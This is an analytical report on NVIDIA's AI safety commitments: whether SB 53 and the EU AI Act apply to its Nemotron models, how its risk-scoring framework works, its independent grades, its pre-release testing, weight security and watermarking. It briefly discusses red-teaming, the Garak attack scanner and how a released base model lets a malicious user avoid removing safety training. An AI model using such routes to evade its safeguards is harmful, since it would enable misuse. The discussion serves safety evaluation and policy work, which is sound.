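The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of those issues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that the law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including for models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, though it is legally unclear what counts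 as a violation. Similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) take effect in January 2027.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (100 trillion trillion). A frontier developer must publish a framework if it also has annual revenue above $500 million. NVIDIA easily meets the revenue threshold, so whether it must publish a framework depends on how many operations it has used to train a single model.

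Nemotron 3 Ultra appears to fall well short of California's threshold. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the model has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the main training run took roughly 6.6 trillion trillion operations, about a fifteenth of the threshold. Later fine-tuning also counts towards the total, but it is very unlikely to have used 14 times as much computing power as the main run.

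NVIDIA does not appear to have published a framework under SB 53, which is consistent with that estimate. It could have trained a larger model without disclosing it, but there is no public evidence that it has.

The next generation of Nemotron may not reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations either. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in August 2026, described plans for the model based on reporting by The Information. If a model of that size also used a tenth of its parameters for each token, NVIDIA would have to train it on about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than eight times as many as it used for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

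A state law might be enough to end the pledge, because the White House text refers to "regulations" without saying that they must be federal. But SB 53 covers only part of the list. It is mainly about catastrophic risk and does not require companies to watermark images, pay people who find flaws, or study bias. The clause leaves open the possibility that only the commitments on testing and reporting have lapsed.

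There is a stronger objection to reading the expiry clause as ending the pledge now in NVIDIA's case. If its models are too small for SB 53, the law does not require it to do any of the things it promised, so NVIDIA would have neither a voluntary commitment nor a legal duty. The drafters can hardly have wanted that. The same reasoning applies to New York and Illinois if NVIDIA's models also fall below their thresholds.

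European law may affect NVIDIA sooner. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training run used about two-thirds of that. A trillion-parameter model with the same proportions, trained on the same amount of text, would exceed it. Developers of models with systemic risk have legal obligations, and Stelling and colleagues note that they can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a risk framework. It would be odd for a European law to end a pledge to the White House, but the Act could make NVIDIA do some of the same things.

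### The Seoul commitments

Soon after the change of administration, NVIDIA joined a second set of safety pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies had accepted these at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but NVIDIA was not one of them. On 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that NVIDIA, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai had joined. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update to its list of companies that day.

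These commitments are also voluntary, but they are more specific about when a company should stop. Signatories promise to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. In extreme cases, they promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

NVIDIA had published its framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, by March 2025, when it was on METR's list. The current version applies from August 2025. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and MiniMax, had still not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues wrote their study.

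### How NVIDIA assesses risk

NVIDIA first gives each product a risk level from 1 to 5, based on its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it operates. The factor with the highest risk determines the level. For example, a program that recognises objects is low-risk when it counts stock in a shop and higher-risk when it identifies surgical instruments. Level 4 requires a detailed assessment and approval by the head of the business unit, while level 5 requires approval by an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

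In the detailed assessment, staff score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying three numbers:

- **Likelihood** runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability).
- **Severity** is the sum of two scores, one for how long the harm lasts and one for how suddenly it begins, and also runs from 1 to 4.
- **Observability** adds a score for how hard the hazard is to detect to one for how hard it is to predict. It runs from 1 to 4 as well.

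Staff then choose safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. In NVIDIA's example, a language model's risk score for spreading disinformation falls from 49 to 5 after the company blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark. The example is presumably only an illustration, because the scores NVIDIA lists can combine to give 48 or 64 but nothing in between.

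A more serious weakness for catastrophic risks is that the formula's measure of severity does not include the number of people harmed. A fault that kills one person and a weapon that kills thousands could both receive the maximum. Multiplying by likelihood also lowers the ranking of rare disasters. A permanent, instantaneous, random and undetected harm with a very low probability scores 16, the same as a frequent but intermittent fault that develops rapidly, is hard to detect and occurs uniformly. NVIDIA says the scores are for comparing risks and informing trade-offs, and they may work well enough for ordinary products. It also plans to stress-test frontier models against extreme scenarios, which would help with dangers the scoring misses.

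NVIDIA does not specify a score at which it would stop developing a model. It says it has mechanisms to pause development "when necessary" and risk teams with authority to intervene in launches, but it does not define the conditions for either. The Seoul commitments ask for such a threshold, so the document only partly fulfils them.

It is also unclear how much of the document applies to NVIDIA's current models. NVIDIA defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, and says it is not developing any. That definition is much narrower than the scope clause NVIDIA signed. Nemotron 3 Ultra is within the pledge's scope, since NVIDIA calls it "our most capable model yet", but it is not a frontier model by NVIDIA's definition.

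The model could still be a level 5 product, because that level includes both models with a wide variety of undefined capabilities and agents that act without a user's approval. NVIDIA does not give the model's risk level on its model card.

### What independent graders thought

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave NVIDIA's document 16% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median for the twelve companies was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest score, 34%. NVIDIA tied with xAI for eighth place.

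NVIDIA scored 23% for governance, slightly above the median of 20%. It scored below the median in the other three areas, with 14% for identifying risks, 11% for analysing and evaluating them, and 14% for treating them. The researchers found that no company commits to a process for discovering entirely new kinds of risk, though NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks".

These figures are not comparable with the 50% that NVIDIA received for its White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a demanding standard, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 54%. They graded only the frameworks, so a company could do better or worse in practice than its score suggests. They gave less credit for discretionary wording, which is common in NVIDIA's document. For example, withdrawing or deleting a dangerous model "can be considered"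 as a last resort.

### Testing models before release

The weakest part of NVIDIA's public reporting in 2024 was the lack of safety evaluations for the most severe risks, and the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA released on 4 June 2026, does not fill that gap. The card includes more than 30 benchmark results for coding, mathematics, knowledge, long documents and languages, but none for help with weapons, hacking attacks or self-replication. It discusses bias in the training data. It also lists training data on malicious code and on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, but training a model to behave safely is not the same as testing what it can do.

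The main card does not give customers any test results on the dangers that the White House listed first. NVIDIA may still have tested for them. The card refers readers to separate safety, bias and privacy documents, and NVIDIA also published a long technical report.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 paper on releasing open-weight models, lists three main methods that developers use for such testing: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. One automated test has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory. The paper describes the field as immature and the methods as often opaque, so even a published result would need careful reading.

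NVIDIA's risk assessment covers the first two methods. It names WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, and describes using experts to attack a model, but it does not mention trials with people. NVIDIA also says it uses Garak, its open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, as a "highest-priority assessment" before release. Garak mainly checks whether known attacks work on a model and does not measure how much the model could help someone make a weapon. The assessment's list of potential frontier hazards omits self-replication, one of the risks in the White House text.

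Testing before release matters more for NVIDIA because once it publishes a model's weights, it no longer needs to guard them but also loses most ways of correcting a mistake. In its risk assessment, NVIDIA suggests checking customers' identities, limiting their use, blocking misuse and returning to an earlier version. These measures work on a service that NVIDIA runs, but not on copies of the model on other people's computers.

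NVIDIA acknowledges that it has fewer ways to reduce risk when people can download a model. It says it can lower a model's risk level from 5 to 4 by technically restricting the model to conditions in which it has been tested, but that would be hard to enforce once the weights are published. Its plan to restrict fine-tuning in its NeMo Customizer software would not stop someone from fine-tuning a downloaded model with different software.

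For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA also released the base model, which has not gone through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, along with training data and instructions. A malicious user could start from the base model and avoid having to remove the safety training added later. Useful testing would therefore cover both what the model can do without its safeguards and whether the finished version refuses dangerous requests.

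This release may have added little danger. The full-precision model needs at least eight of NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs, or 16 of the older H100s, which is more than most people own. In NVIDIA's own results, it also scored lower on most tests than Kimi-K2.6, another downloadable model, so someone looking for a capable model to misuse would already have had alternatives. But NVIDIA still promised to test its own models, even if better ones are available elsewhere.

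### Weight security, bounties and watermarks

NVIDIA has published a little more about protecting weights since it scored zero on this in the 2024 study. It says it will initially restrict access to a model's weights to essential staff and put rigorous security in place if the model shows frontier capabilities before deployment. This resembles one part of the White House commitment but applies under a much narrower condition. The pledge would have covered Nemotron 3 Ultra from the start of its development in December 2025 until its release six months later, while NVIDIA's own rule might not have covered it at all. The document containing that rule also does not describe a programme for detecting insider threats, which the pledge requires.

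That period still matters for a model NVIDIA intends to publish. If someone stole the weights early, they could use the model before NVIDIA had finished testing it, and NVIDIA could no longer hold it back.

NVIDIA lets outsiders report problems with a model's quality, risks or security through the model card. Garak also lets volunteers contribute new ways of attacking language models. Neither the card nor the risk assessment mentions the kind of reward the pledge requires. NVIDIA could run a bounty programme separately, so these two documents do not show whether it has kept this promise.

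In the risk assessment, NVIDIA says that open-source tools for hidden watermarks "may be used" with its models. It encourages developers to add visible labels but does not build them into its own foundation models. The pledge allows either watermarks or provenance data, so the lack of a visible label is not a breach.

Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of video models, is a better test of this commitment than the language model the researchers scored in 2024. The assessment describes filters that block harmful prompts and videos and blur faces, but does not establish whether Cosmos videos carry a hidden watermark. The pledge is meant to help people recognise AI-generated video even when it looks harmless, which these filters do not address.

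### Nemotron 4 and shared testing tools

On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced new open models and tools, including Model Risk Bench, a framework that helps companies assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, bias and data leaks when they deploy a model. *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Microsoft, Hugging Face, MITRE, Cisco and Scale AI among the contributors. The framework fits the White House commitment to develop shared standards better than anything NVIDIA had shown by 2024. However, it is a tool for NVIDIA's customers, and its release does not show that NVIDIA has tested its own models for the most severe risks or shared its findings with other developers.

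NVIDIA plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027, followed by Ultra and Lightning versions. The commitments on red-teaming and public reporting will cover any of these models that is more powerful overall than Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA describes the family as multimodal, so the watermarking commitment could also apply if any of the models generate images or sound.
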